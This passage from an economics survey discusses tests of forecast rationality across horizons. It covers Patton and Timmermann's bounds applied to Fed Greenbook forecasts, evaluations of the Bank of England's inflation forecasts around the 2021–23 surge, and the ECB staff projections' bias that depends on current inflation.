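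Patton and Timmermann compare forecasts of the same quarter, so their bounds hold even if the economy becomes calmer over time. If they compared forecasts of different periods, a one-year forecast made in 1982 for a turbulent 1983 could easily have a larger error than a three-year forecast for the calmer year of 1985, even if both were rational. The bounds also hold if the shortest-horizon forecast replaces the outturn, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a data vintage. But a test without outturns can only check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, so a forecaster who made consistent forecasts of some unrelated series would pass.

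### One regression for all horizons

Patton and Timmermann also proposed a single regression that includes every forecast. For the Greenbook's horizons of zero to five quarters, it has the outturn on the left and, on the right, the longest forecast and the five revisions that followed it:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_5\,\hat y_{t|t-5} + \sum_{j=0}^{4}\beta_j R_{t|t-j} + u_t.$$

Here $R_{t|t-j}$ is the revision that staff made $j$ quarters before quarter $t$. If the forecasts are rational, the intercept is zero and all six slopes are one. A slope of one half on a revision would suggest that staff overreacted in that round, and a slope above one would suggest that they revised too little.

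The longest forecast plus all the revisions equals the nowcast, so the regression tests whether any earlier forecast could have improved the nowcast. Staff who always nowcast inflation perfectly would therefore pass, however bad their year-ahead forecasts were. Another version replaces the outturn with the nowcast on the left-hand side and drops the last revision from the right. It tests whether earlier forecasts predict the last revision, much as Nordhaus's test does.

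### A model that passes at one quarter and fails at two

A misspecified model can produce forecasts that look rational at one horizon and irrational at the next. In Patton and Timmermann's example, the variable, measured from its mean, follows

$$y_t = 0.1\,y_{t-1} + 0.8\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t,$$

but the forecaster's model has only one lag. Fitted to this series, the one-lag model has a coefficient of $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$. The forecaster predicts half of today's value for next quarter and, applying the model twice, a quarter of it for the quarter after.

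Patton and Timmermann say that a Mincer–Zarnowitz test would not detect the missing lag. That is true one quarter ahead but not two. One quarter ahead, the forecaster's coefficient of 0.5 is the best for a forecast from one lag, so the slope is 1. Two quarters ahead, the best coefficient is 0.85 and the forecaster uses 0.25, so the slope is $0.85/0.25 = 3.4$. This slope, the last two rows of the table and the column for the best possible forecast are calculated from their numbers. The mean squared errors are fractions of the variable's variance.

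| Quarters ahead | Coefficient used | Best coefficient on one lag | Mincer–Zarnowitz slope | Mean squared error | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 11.7 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The forecasts are more accurate two quarters ahead than one, which breaks the rule that errors rise with the horizon. The one-quarter forecasts are far from rational. Their mean squared error is nearly three times the minimum, and each error helps to predict the next. They still pass the Mincer–Zarnowitz test because their errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts.

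These coefficients are extreme, since inflation usually resembles its value last quarter more than its value two quarters ago. If the true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the one-lag model has a coefficient of 0.71. As the horizon lengthens, its errors grow and its forecasts vary less, as they should. Yet the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope rises from 1 at one quarter to 1.3 at two, 1.8 at four and 3.6 at eight, because the model misses some of the persistence in inflation and its forecasts return to the mean too fast. This problem doesn't show up in the one-quarter slope because the forecaster chose the coefficient to fit that horizon.

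The bounds and the Mincer–Zarnowitz test thus detect different faults. The forecaster in the earlier example who expected the inflation gap to close too fast satisfies every bound but fails the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. Another forecaster, who halves the best one-quarter forecast of the gap and adds random noise with a variance of 0.44, passes the test because the slope is exactly 1. But this forecast violates a bound, because its variance is 0.89, lower than the 1.14 of the best forecast two quarters ahead.

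### How often the tests are wrong

Patton and Timmermann simulated 1,000 samples of 100 quarters from an autoregression resembling American consumer price inflation, and set each test to reject rational forecasts 10% of the time. They then worsened the forecasts by adding random noise. In one experiment the noise was equally large at all horizons, and in the other it was zero at the shortest horizon and grew with the horizon. The table shows how often each test rejected rationality with eight horizons and inflation measured without error.

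| Test | Rational forecasts | Equal noise | Noise rising with horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors rise with horizon | 5% | 13% | 0% |
| Forecast variance falls with horizon | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Revision bound | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| Single regression on outturns | 9% | 99% | 12% |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz, shortest horizon only | 14% | 100% | 14% |
| All multi-horizon tests and the shortest-horizon test combined | 6% | 100% | 100% |

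The combined test uses the Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. It seldom rejects rational forecasts, and it detects both kinds of noise. With four horizons, however, it detected rising noise in only 52% of samples.

An alternative is to estimate the Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions for all horizons together and test them jointly. With eight horizons, that test rejected rational forecasts in at least 84% of samples. Applying the Bonferroni rule to eight separate Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions reduced false rejections to about 20%, still twice the intended rate. Overlapping errors are probably the cause again.

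The best-known bound, that errors should rise with the horizon, is among the least useful here because noise that increases with the horizon makes the errors rise more steeply, which still satisfies the bound. The single regression also missed this noise because the shortest forecast contained none.

The detection rates are high partly because the spoiled forecasts were so bad. The equal noise had 0.7 times the variance of inflation and almost three times the variance of the best one-quarter forecast. Subtler faults would go undetected more often.

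### The Greenbook results

Patton and Timmermann applied the tests to forecasts of quarterly growth in GDP, the GDP deflator and consumer prices from Faust and Wright's Greenbook data. The main sample has 79 quarters, from 1981Q2 to 2000Q4. Where staff produced more than one Greenbook in a quarter, they used the earlier one. They did not account for the fact that staff forecasts assume a path for interest rates. P-values below 0.05 in the table are rejections at the usual level.

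| Test | Output growth | GDP deflator | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mincer–Zarnowitz, nowcast only | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.699 |
| Squared errors rise with horizon | 0.591 | 0.966 | 0.639 |
| Forecast variance falls with horizon | 0.916 | 0.026 | 0.719 |
| Revision bound | 0.560 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Single regression on outturns | 0.709 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Single regression on nowcasts | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
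| All tests combined | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

For all three variables, the nowcasts pass the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, but the combined test across horizons rejects rationality. The deflator forecasts passed Rossi and Sekhposyan's full-sample tests at every horizon, though over a longer period in which opposite biases cancelled out.

For output growth, the rejection comes almost entirely from the regression on nowcasts. The staff's last revision to the growth forecast was predictable from their earlier forecasts, but no test that used actual GDP data rejected rationality.

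The deflator forecasts did worst. Their variance rose with the horizon when it should have fallen, and their covariance with the outcome barely changed. Their revisions violated the revision bound, yet the forecasts grew more accurate as the forecast quarter approached. By the algebra above, this is possible only if the revisions were related to the forecasts they replaced.

A likely reason is that staff's early forecasts were too high and they then lowered them. The tests use average squares and products in place of variances and covariances. This makes no difference if forecasts are rational, but it matters a great deal if revisions tend to go one way. Suppose that inflation averages 3% and staff lower their forecast by 0.1 points each quarter. The average squared revision is 0.01, while twice the average product of revision and outturn is −0.6, so the bound fails badly. Capistrán found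 that staff over-predicted inflation from 1979 to 1998, which covers most of this sample. If the over-prediction was greatest at long horizons and in the early 1980s, when inflation was high, it would also have made the long-horizon forecasts more variable. Staff would have produced that pattern if they were slow to learn that the long-run mean of inflation was falling.

The regression on outturns also rejects rationality at the short horizon for the deflator and consumer prices, so earlier forecasts could have improved the nowcasts in this sample. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test did not detect this because it uses only the nowcast.

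Patton and Timmermann repeated the tests on all 89 quarters with at least one forecast. Faust and Wright's Greenbooks run from 1980 to 2000, so the ten extra quarters are apparently five at the start that have only shorter-horizon forecasts and five at the end that have only longer-horizon ones. The combined test still rejects for all three variables, but several individual results change:

| Test | 79 quarters | 89 quarters |
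|---|---|---|
| Deflator: forecast variance falls with horizon | 0.026 | 0.554 |
| Deflator: Mincer–Zarnowitz, nowcast only | 0.313 | 0.012 |
| Consumer prices: squared errors rise with horizon | 0.639 | 0.000 |
| Consumer prices: Mincer–Zarnowitz, nowcast only | 0.699 | 0.037 |

The changes in the bounds tests may have little to do with rationality. The tests require every short-horizon forecast to have a longer-horizon one for the same quarter, and the extra quarters break this matching. They add the volatile inflation of 1980 only to the short horizons and the calmer inflation of 2001 only to the long ones. This could make consumer price errors seem to fall with the horizon and hide the rise in the variance of deflator forecasts. The nowcast test needs no matching, so its reversal is more troubling. Adding about five quarters from 1980 and early 1981 was enough to turn a comfortable pass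 into a failure.

### Start dates, instability and estimated models

The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published Patton and Timmermann's article in 2012 with comments by other economists. Croushore (2012), in *Comment*, welcomed the tests but warned that the results might depend on the period chosen. In Croushore's own tests of the Survey of Professional Forecasters' inflation forecasts, whether the forecasts appeared biased depended on the first or last year of the sample. A sample's start date is often accidental, and economists might have drawn different conclusions about the survey had it begun five or ten years later. The nowcast results for 79 and 89 quarters show the same sensitivity to the sample. The combined tests reject rationality in both samples, but the samples differ little, and both lie mostly in two decades of falling or low inflation.

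Croushore also found that tests of bias produce many more rejections with first-release data than with later data. This does little to weaken the Greenbook results, because the deflator and output growth forecasts fail tests that use no outturns, and consumer price data are revised only slightly.

A major overhaul of the national accounts can also change what staff are forecasting. In January 1996, American statisticians changed how they calculate real GDP and reclassified some government purchases as investment. Forecasts made before and after that date may not describe quite the same variable, so revisions between them could look irrational when they are not. Because the horizons extend to five quarters at most, only five of the 79 quarters had forecasts from both before and after the overhaul. The overhaul is therefore unlikely to explain the rejections by itself, but a few large revisions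 could matter for output growth, where the result depends mainly on one regression.

Croushore's remaining objection is that a forecaster may not be able to use a rejection to improve the forecasts. A forecaster can correct a steady bias by adding a constant, but a violated bound does not show how to correct the forecast. The single regression does suggest new weights for the old forecasts, but Croushore notes that errors which look predictable in hindsight often do not help anyone forecast better in real time. The Greenbook rejections show that the forecasts were inconsistent over the sample, but not that staff could have corrected them at the time.

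Rossi (2012) also commented on the article. The instability that Rossi and Sekhposyan later examined is a problem here too. Patton and Timmermann's bounds allow for changes in volatility, but their tests average over the whole sample and can miss a failure confined to part of it. This limitation is no reason to dismiss the rejections they did find, though slow learning about a new policy regime could explain some of them.

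Patton and Timmermann's simulations assume that the forecaster knows the true coefficients, but real forecasters have to estimate them. Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2011), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, showed that this can make a test reject too often even in a stable economy. They simulated a forecaster who uses the right one-lag model, estimates it on 1,000 observations and forecasts the next 500. The regression on forecasts alone, set to reject 5% of the time, rejected 11.6% of the time, because small mistakes in the coefficients persist through all 500 forecasts and make the revisions slightly predictable.

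To correct this, they simulate many series from the estimated model, re-estimate the model on each, and record how large the test statistic gets when the model is right. This lowered the rate of false rejections to 4.6%. It also reduced the test's power to detect an omitted second lag, from 49% to 32% when the lag's coefficient was 0.1, but only from 98% to 93% when it was 0.2.

The remedy requires a model that the researcher can simulate, but the Greenbook forecasts combine models and judgement, so nobody can say how much estimation error inflates the Greenbook rejections. The p-value of 0.022 for consumer prices in the regression on nowcasts could easily be partly due to estimation error. Results with p-values below 0.001, such as the rejection of the revision bound for the deflator, are harder to explain that way.

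## The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

The Fed staff forecasts that economists have tested reach little more than a year ahead. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts every quarter, originally up to two years ahead and now up to three, so its record covers the horizons that matter most for policy.

The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office examined the forecasts made up to 2014. According to Abiry and colleagues, its 2015 report found no bias in the inflation forecasts and no inefficiency up to a year ahead. Inflation had exceeded the forecasts on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. At most horizons, the forecasts were more accurate than those of private firms and other central banks. The office could say little about three-year forecasts because many of the outturns were not yet known.

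Inflation then rose to 10.8% in late 2022, far above anything the Bank had forecast a year earlier, and the Bank asked former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke to review its methods. The Bernanke Review (2024) concluded that the Bank's accuracy had worsened about as much as that of other central banks and outside forecasters. It also recommended that staff regularly identify large errors and their causes. The Bank's January 2026 evaluation is a response to that recommendation.

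### Accuracy at each horizon

The Bank of England reports these root mean squared errors for inflation, in percentage points:

| Quarters being forecast | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–25 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The nowcasts stayed accurate throughout the surge, while the typical one-year error grew sixfold. The figures for 2015–19 make the three-year forecasts look more accurate than they were. The evaluation starts with forecasts made in February 2015, whose three-year outturns arrived in 2018, so the three-year figure of 0.5 is based on only eight overlapping errors. The three-year errors for 2022–25 come from forecasts made between 2019 and 2022, mostly before anyone could have foreseen the surge.

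Comparing the Bank's forecasts with those of simple models over the same years allows for the unusual shocks, because the shocks affected both. In the next table, Abiry and colleagues divide each model's root mean squared error by the Bank's, so a figure above one means the Bank was more accurate. The random walk model forecasts that inflation will stay at its latest rate.

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
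|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 3.21 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Random walk | 3.22 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| COMPASS alone | 3.13 | 1.78 | 1.59 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| COMPASS with the Bank's near-term forecasts and assumptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The autoregression's errors are three times as large as the Bank's for the current quarter, 22% larger one year ahead and only 2% larger two years ahead. The random walk remains much worse because it carries high inflation forward indefinitely, whereas the Bank's forecasts and the autoregression have inflation returning towards normal.

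The last two rows show where the Bank's early lead comes from. The statistical models for the first few quarters treat the detailed components of the consumer price index separately and allow for seasonal patterns and shifting trends. Staff then make COMPASS, the structural model, start from these near-term forecasts. On its own, COMPASS is no more accurate than an autoregression. With the near-term forecasts and the Bank's assumptions about energy prices and other inputs, it is as accurate as the published forecasts for the first year and slightly more accurate after that. The Bank's lead depends heavily on information about the first few quarters, and it fades as that information becomes less useful.

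The small advantage of COMPASS at two and three years may reflect hindsight, so it is not clear evidence that the committee's judgement made the forecasts worse. Abiry and colleagues used the 2025 version of the model, which the Bank redesigned after seeing what energy prices did to inflation. They re-estimated it using only the data available at each date, but this could not remove the hindsight in its design.

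A few very large misses can decide such comparisons. When errors are squared, the one-year miss of 7.4 points for the last quarter of 2022 counts about 150 times as much as an ordinary miss of 0.6, and it accounts for about 25% of the total squared error in the one-year forecasts. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024), a staff study updated in 2025, compares median squared errors instead. By that measure, the autoregression's error for forecasts since 2011 was 41% larger than the Bank's at two years and 9% larger at three. For forecasts since 1997, it was 2% larger at two years and 19% smaller at three. The Bank's advantage at long horizons therefore depends on both the measure and the period.

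Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, tested whether the Bank's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of a random walk and an autoregression. The tests used several measures of error, including some that penalise under-prediction more than over-prediction or the reverse. Because each half of the sample, 2014–18 and 2019–23, has only 20 quarters, Coroneo required a test statistic of 2.57 for significance at the 5% level instead of the usual 1.96. The Bank's errors were smaller in almost every comparison. In the first half, its lead was significant on every measure only for the current quarter and eight quarters ahead. In the second half, significance depended on the measure. With absolute errors, which give large misses less weight, the Bank beat the random walk at all horizons and the autoregression up to a year ahead.

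Professional forecasters were harder for the Bank to beat. Coroneo compared the Bank's forecasts with a Treasury survey of about 30 professionals at one, two and four quarters ahead. The only significant difference was at four quarters, where the Bank did better if over-prediction was penalised more heavily than under-prediction, because the professionals had over-predicted inflation more. The survey provides only 20 usable forecasts at each horizon, one a year, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the professionals clearly made errors similar to the Bank's in 2022.

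### Bias and efficiency at each horizon

The Bank of England also reports average errors and tests of weak efficiency:

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 2015–25 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Average error, 2015–19 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average error, 2022–25 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Autoregression's average error, 2022–25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
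| Mincer–Zarnowitz test, 2015–25 (p-value) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Errors unrelated to revisions, 2015–25 (p-value) | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.54 | n/a |

The forecasts pass the Mincer–Zarnowitz test comfortably up to a year ahead and narrowly at two years, but fail it at three. The Bank still concludes that there is limited evidence against weak efficiency. The failure at three years is indeed less conclusive than it would appear from the p-value alone, because the test uses only 31 overlapping errors and most of the three-year forecasts were too close to 2% to give a reliable slope.

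In 2022–25 the autoregression under-predicted inflation by as much as the Bank did at horizons of two and three years, and by considerably more at one year. It contains no committee judgement, structural equations or assumptions about energy, so none of these is needed to explain an under-prediction of nearly four points. But like the Bank's forecasts, its forecasts soon return to the low inflation of earlier decades. If inflation had become more persistent, both would have missed the change.

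The other efficiency tests have little power at long horizons. A coefficient of 1 in the regression of errors on revisions would mean that staff should have revised their forecasts by twice as much. The coefficient's standard error is 0.05 for the current quarter, 0.54 at five quarters and 3.6 at nine, so at nine quarters the estimate would have to exceed about 7 to be significant. Another test checks whether earlier revisions predict the last one, and its p-value is 0.07.

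The record before the pandemic also looks clean partly because the Bank's sample begins in February 2015. It leaves out the one-year forecasts made in 2014, which missed the fall in British inflation to about zero in 2015. For 2014–18, Coroneo reports average errors of about −0.5 points at one, two and three years, so the forecasts were too high on average. Inflation slightly exceeded the forecasts in the years up to 2014, fell short of them in 2014–18 and greatly exceeded them after 2020. Anyone who corrected the forecasts in 2018 for their recent bias would have lowered them and made the later errors larger.

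Kanngiesser and Willems nevertheless call the inflation forecasts unbiased because the median error since 2011 is close to zero at every horizon, although the mean errors show under-prediction. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose 30 of 41 two-year errors scatter around −0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 11 are all about 5 points. The mean error is 1.1 points, but the median, the 21st error in order of size, is one of the higher ordinary errors, at about 0.2. Eleven large misses in a row, nearly three years of forecasts, have little effect on the median.

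The median describes the forecasts in an ordinary quarter and is a sensible guide if the surge was a single piece of bad luck. It cannot rule out a fault that appeared only after 2021. Judging whether there was one requires looking at what caused the errors.

### Energy prices and the peak of inflation

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return to near 2% by the end of 2023. Its forecast for the last quarter of 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. The Bank had assumed that gas prices would follow the futures market for about six months and then level off. By the third quarter of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the assumed price was 77% below the actual one.

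Staff later reran the August 2021 forecast in COMPASS with actual energy prices. Including the effect of energy on firms' costs, this raised the forecast for late 2022 by about 4 percentage points, roughly half the miss. According to the Bank of England, unexpectedly high export prices in the rest of the world explain almost another point under the usual assumptions. Staff attribute 2 more points to firms passing on these costs faster and more fully than usual. The last estimate is less secure because staff made it after the event, by examining the components of inflation. It also partly reflects a fault in the models, which assumed a slower response.

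Kanngiesser and Willems took a different approach, regressing the inflation error at each horizon on the error in the assumed direct contribution of energy to inflation:

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.15 | 2.06 |
| Share of variance explained | 13% | 51% | 52% | 61% | 71% | 69% |

If energy mattered only through household bills and petrol, the coefficient would be one. A coefficient of two at longer horizons partly reflects firms passing on their own energy costs. It probably also includes the effects of shortages and other shocks that occurred at the same time, so the COMPASS estimate is a better guide to how much energy contributed.

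Forecast errors would rise with the horizon even if staff had done nothing wrong. Staff know energy prices in the current quarter, so an energy shock barely affects the nowcast, but it can cause large errors in every forecast made a year or more before.

Some of the energy errors were avoidable, though. In August 2022, with gas prices near their peak, the Bank assumed in its main forecast that they would stay high, although futures prices implied a fall. It forecast inflation of 9.5% for the third quarter of 2023, but the actual rate was 6.7%. The committee had considered a scenario based on futures prices in August, and in November 2022 it used futures prices for the full length of the main forecast. Because those prices were available in August, this error looks more like inefficiency than bad luck, even if gas prices later fell faster than the futures market had implied.

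### Why inflation stayed high

Energy does not explain what followed. The forecasts made from August 2021 onwards under-predicted inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 points on average. This is less than the 3.9 points in the table above because it leaves out forecasts made before August 2021, which missed the peak itself. Errors calculated from the forecasts that Abiry and colleagues publish show how the misses changed:

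| Forecast made in | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| February 2022 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| May 2022 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| August 2022 | −2.3 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| November 2022 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 |

The two-year forecasts made in May and August 2022 were nearly exact, probably because two errors offset each other. Energy prices fell by more than staff had assumed, which should have left inflation below the forecast, but other prices must have risen by more than staff expected.

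The Bank of England thinks that much of this came from second-round effects, in which high inflation raises expected inflation and wages, which push prices up again. A model by Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard, adapted to Britain, implies that these effects added nearly a percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Staff had also expected world export prices to fall for longer than they did, which accounts for about half a point of the average two-year error. Workers may have become more determined to recover lost purchasing power, or firms may have changed how they set prices, but so far there is little evidence of lasting changes of this kind.

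From 2023 the committee used its judgement to raise its forecasts to allow for more persistent inflation. The Bank says this made the errors smaller on average. But the one-year forecasts made in May, August and November 2023 were too high by roughly 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, so the committee still had no reliable measure of persistence.

Errors in the assumed energy prices and interest rates explain little of the later misses, so the case for a fault in the Bank's understanding is stronger for them than for the peak. But that case is based on only nine overlapping two-year errors and five three-year ones. Outside forecasters' errors at these horizons were about as large as the Bank's over 2015–25, so those forecasters probably shared any fault.

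### Testing the links between wages, unemployment and inflation

If the Bank's models understate how strongly wages affect prices, inflation should exceed the forecast most when the Bank expects wages to grow quickly. Blanchard and Daniel Leigh introduced a test of this kind in 2013, using forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Economic growth had fallen furthest short of forecast in European countries where the IMF expected the largest spending cuts and tax rises, which suggested that it had underestimated how much these would reduce growth.

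Kanngiesser and Willems apply the test to the Bank in three steps. They first regress the inflation error $h$ quarters ahead on the Bank's forecast of another variable $x$, such as wage growth, made at the same time:

$$e^{\pi}_{t+h|t} = \alpha_h + \beta_h\,\hat x_{t+2|t} + u_{t+h}.$$

If the forecast is efficient, $\beta_h$ is zero, because the Bank already had its own wage forecast when it forecast inflation. The test uses the wage forecast for two quarters ahead, which is near enough to be informative. Actual wages would be unsuitable because the Bank did not know them yet and because unexpected inflation can itself raise wages.

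The second step allows for the Bank's errors in forecasting $x$. If wages tend to rise by less than forecast, $\beta_h$ will understate the problem. Kanngiesser and Willems therefore run a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression for $x$ two quarters ahead and take its slope, $\delta$.

Finally, they divide one slope by the other, $\omega_h = \beta_h/\delta$. Suppose that when the Bank forecasts an extra point of wage growth, wages actually grow by an extra 0.8 points and inflation exceeds its forecast by 0.4 points. Then $\omega_h$ is 0.5, and the forecasts understate the effect of a point of wage growth on inflation by half a point. To limit the influence of the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, they give less weight to extreme errors.

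For forecasts since November 2011, they find that the Bank understated the effects of real wage growth and unemployment on inflation two and three years ahead. High unemployment lowered inflation, and low unemployment raised it, by more than the Bank forecast. The Bank also understated how much higher interest rates reduce inflation, an error that, unlike the other two, would have made its forecasts too high in recent years.

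When the sample starts in 1997, the wage result disappears and the unemployment result reverses, so the forecasts appear to have overstated the effect of unemployment. Kanngiesser and Willems suggest that the Bank weakened this link too much in its later forecasts, or that the link itself has become stronger. They also suggest that the Bank may have overestimated the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation. But a constant overestimate would change only the intercept, so overestimation could explain the result only if it was larger when unemployment was high.

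The link between low unemployment and under-predicted inflation may also be a coincidence. British unemployment fell from about 8% in 2011 to less than 4% in 2022, and the largest under-predictions came near the end of that decline. Any shock that raised inflation in those years would make low unemployment look more inflationary than the Bank had thought. Kanngiesser and Willems check whether energy prices distort their results and find little effect. But they control for energy's contribution to inflation at the time of the forecast, which cannot capture later surprises in energy prices.

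The wage result also does not easily explain the errors after 2022. Real wages fell in 2022 because pay rose more slowly than prices. A stronger link from real wages to inflation would therefore have implied inflation below the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, but inflation was usually above them. The Bank of England itself treats the results as indicative, since they are sensitive to the sample and are based on only two variables at a time. It adds that a purely statistical model shows a similar inefficiency in the link between wages and inflation, which makes a fault specific to COMPASS or the committee less likely.

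### Whether the Bank could have reacted sooner

The Bank might have recognised the surge earlier, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Its one-quarter-ahead forecasts from February 2021 to February 2022 were too low five times in a row, by 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 1.7 and 2.1 points. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that a run of growing errors with the same sign signals that the trend has changed, and that slow reactions added to the damage from unpredictable shocks.

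Forecasters often deal with such errors by using an intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. This works if inflation has jumped to a new level but not if it keeps climbing. Suppose a model always predicts 2% and inflation starts to rise by a point each quarter, so the model's errors are 1, 2 and 3 points. With the correction, each one-quarter forecast equals the latest inflation rate and is still a point too low, and a four-quarter forecast is 4 points too low. Castle and colleagues instead use the run of errors to estimate the new trend and build it into the forecast. They report substantial gains over the Bank's projections for 2021–24.

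A much cruder calculation, which extends the recent rise in inflation in a straight line, is more accurate than the Bank's forecast for late 2022 but far less accurate for late 2023. By February 2022 staff knew the first three of the five errors, and inflation had risen from 0.6% to 4.9% in three quarters. The line through those two figures gives 10.6% for the last quarter of 2022. The Bank forecast 5.8%, and inflation was 10.8%. For the last quarter of 2023 the line gives 16.4%. The Bank forecast 2.5%, and inflation was 4.2%.

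A forecaster who follows a new trend also has to recognise when it ends, and can detect this from a run of errors only after the forecasts have begun to overshoot. Castle and colleagues made their case knowing how the whole episode unfolded, so the value of their method in real time will become clearer when inflation next changes course. The method is most likely to help with forecasts a few quarters ahead, which the Bank could have raised sooner in 2021. It helps less at two and three years, where a forecaster has to know how long the new trend will last.

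## The European Central Bank's inflation projections

The Bank of England's long-horizon results depend heavily on a single surge in inflation, but for the euro area, economists had two decades of forecasts to test from before the surge. In *Evaluating the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections*, Kontogeorgos and Lambrias (2022) tested confidential forecasts that European Central Bank (ECB) staff made from 1999 to 2018 for one, four and eight quarters ahead. The inflation forecasts passed standard tests of bias and efficiency over the whole period, so they judged them rational.

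Within that period they found two long stretches of significant bias. Staff under-predicted inflation before the financial crisis of 2008 and over-predicted it after 2013. These opposite biases cancelled out, as they had at the Fed, but the ECB's aim had not shifted nearly as much as American policy did around 1979. Inflation itself had changed, from mostly a little above 2% in the years before the crisis to well below 2% for most of the years after 2013. The bias may therefore have depended on how high inflation was when staff made the forecast.

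The ECB calls its forecasts projections because they rest on assumed paths for interest rates, exchange rates, oil prices and the world economy. Its staff prepare them alone in March and September, and jointly with the euro area's national central banks in June and December. The forecasts are for consumer price inflation, measured as the change in prices from the same quarter a year earlier. Unlike the Fed, the ECB publishes its staff's forecasts almost immediately.

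### Bias that depends on current inflation

Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, tested for this kind of bias with the confidential quarterly forecasts from 1999 to 2023, from the current quarter to eight quarters ahead. The 2025 journal version reaches the same conclusions. They used a test that Florens Odendahl devised with Rossi and Sekhposyan, in which the average error can take one value when current inflation is low and another when it is high:

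$$e_{t+h|t} = \mu_h + \theta_h\,\mathbf{1}(s_t \ge \gamma_h) + u_{t+h}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the inflation rate staff knew when they made the forecast. Granziera and colleagues approximate it by averaging the previous quarter's rate and the rate in the first month of the current quarter. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one when $s_t$ is at or above the threshold $\gamma_h$ and zero otherwise. The average error is $\mu_h$ below the threshold and $\mu_h + \theta_h$ at or above it. The researcher estimates the threshold from the data.

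The estimated threshold was 1.8% at almost every horizon beyond the current quarter. Until July 2021 the ECB aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%", and other economists had inferred from its decisions that in practice it aimed for about 1.8%. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
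| Inflation below threshold | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Inflation above threshold | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Difference (standard error) | 0.13 (0.08) | 0.28 (0.14) | 0.36 (0.20) | 0.46 (0.26) | 0.43 (0.28) |

Across all forecasts, the average error is not significantly different from zero at any horizon. When inflation was above 1.8% at the time of the forecast, however, staff under-predicted it. The under-prediction grew to nearly 0.4 percentage points a year ahead and, according to Granziera and colleagues, declined at longer horizons. The nowcasts did not show this bias.

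The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference between the two states is significant at the 5% level only at the two-quarter horizon, and at the 10% level at one, three and four quarters. Pooling the horizons makes the difference significant at the 1% level, but neighbouring horizons share most of their shocks, so pooling adds less information than the larger number of observations suggests.

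The result also depends on a few forecasts made when inflation was almost exactly at the threshold. Setting the threshold at 1.7% or 1.75% hardly changes the result. At 1.85%, the difference at four quarters falls from 0.46 points to 0.17, and at 1.9% it falls to 0.07. Moving the threshold only reclassifies forecasts made when inflation was between the old and new values, so some of those few forecasts must have been large under-predictions.

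Granziera and colleagues excluded forecast errors of more than 1 percentage point at one and two quarters ahead, 1.5 points at three to five quarters, and 1.75 points at six to eight, so that crises would not drive the results. This removed forecasts made in 2008, when inflation was high, that were far too high because they missed its collapse in 2009, and forecasts made in 2021 that were far too low. The estimates therefore describe the bias in fairly normal times.

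Grouping the forecasts by inflation at the time they were made is important because even a rational forecaster would fail a test that grouped them by conditions when the outturn arrived, as some earlier studies of other forecasts did. When inflation turns out high, unforeseen shocks have often raised it, so forecasts tend to have been too low. When Granziera and colleagues grouped the forecasts by conditions at the outturn, the under-prediction at four quarters doubled to 0.75 points.

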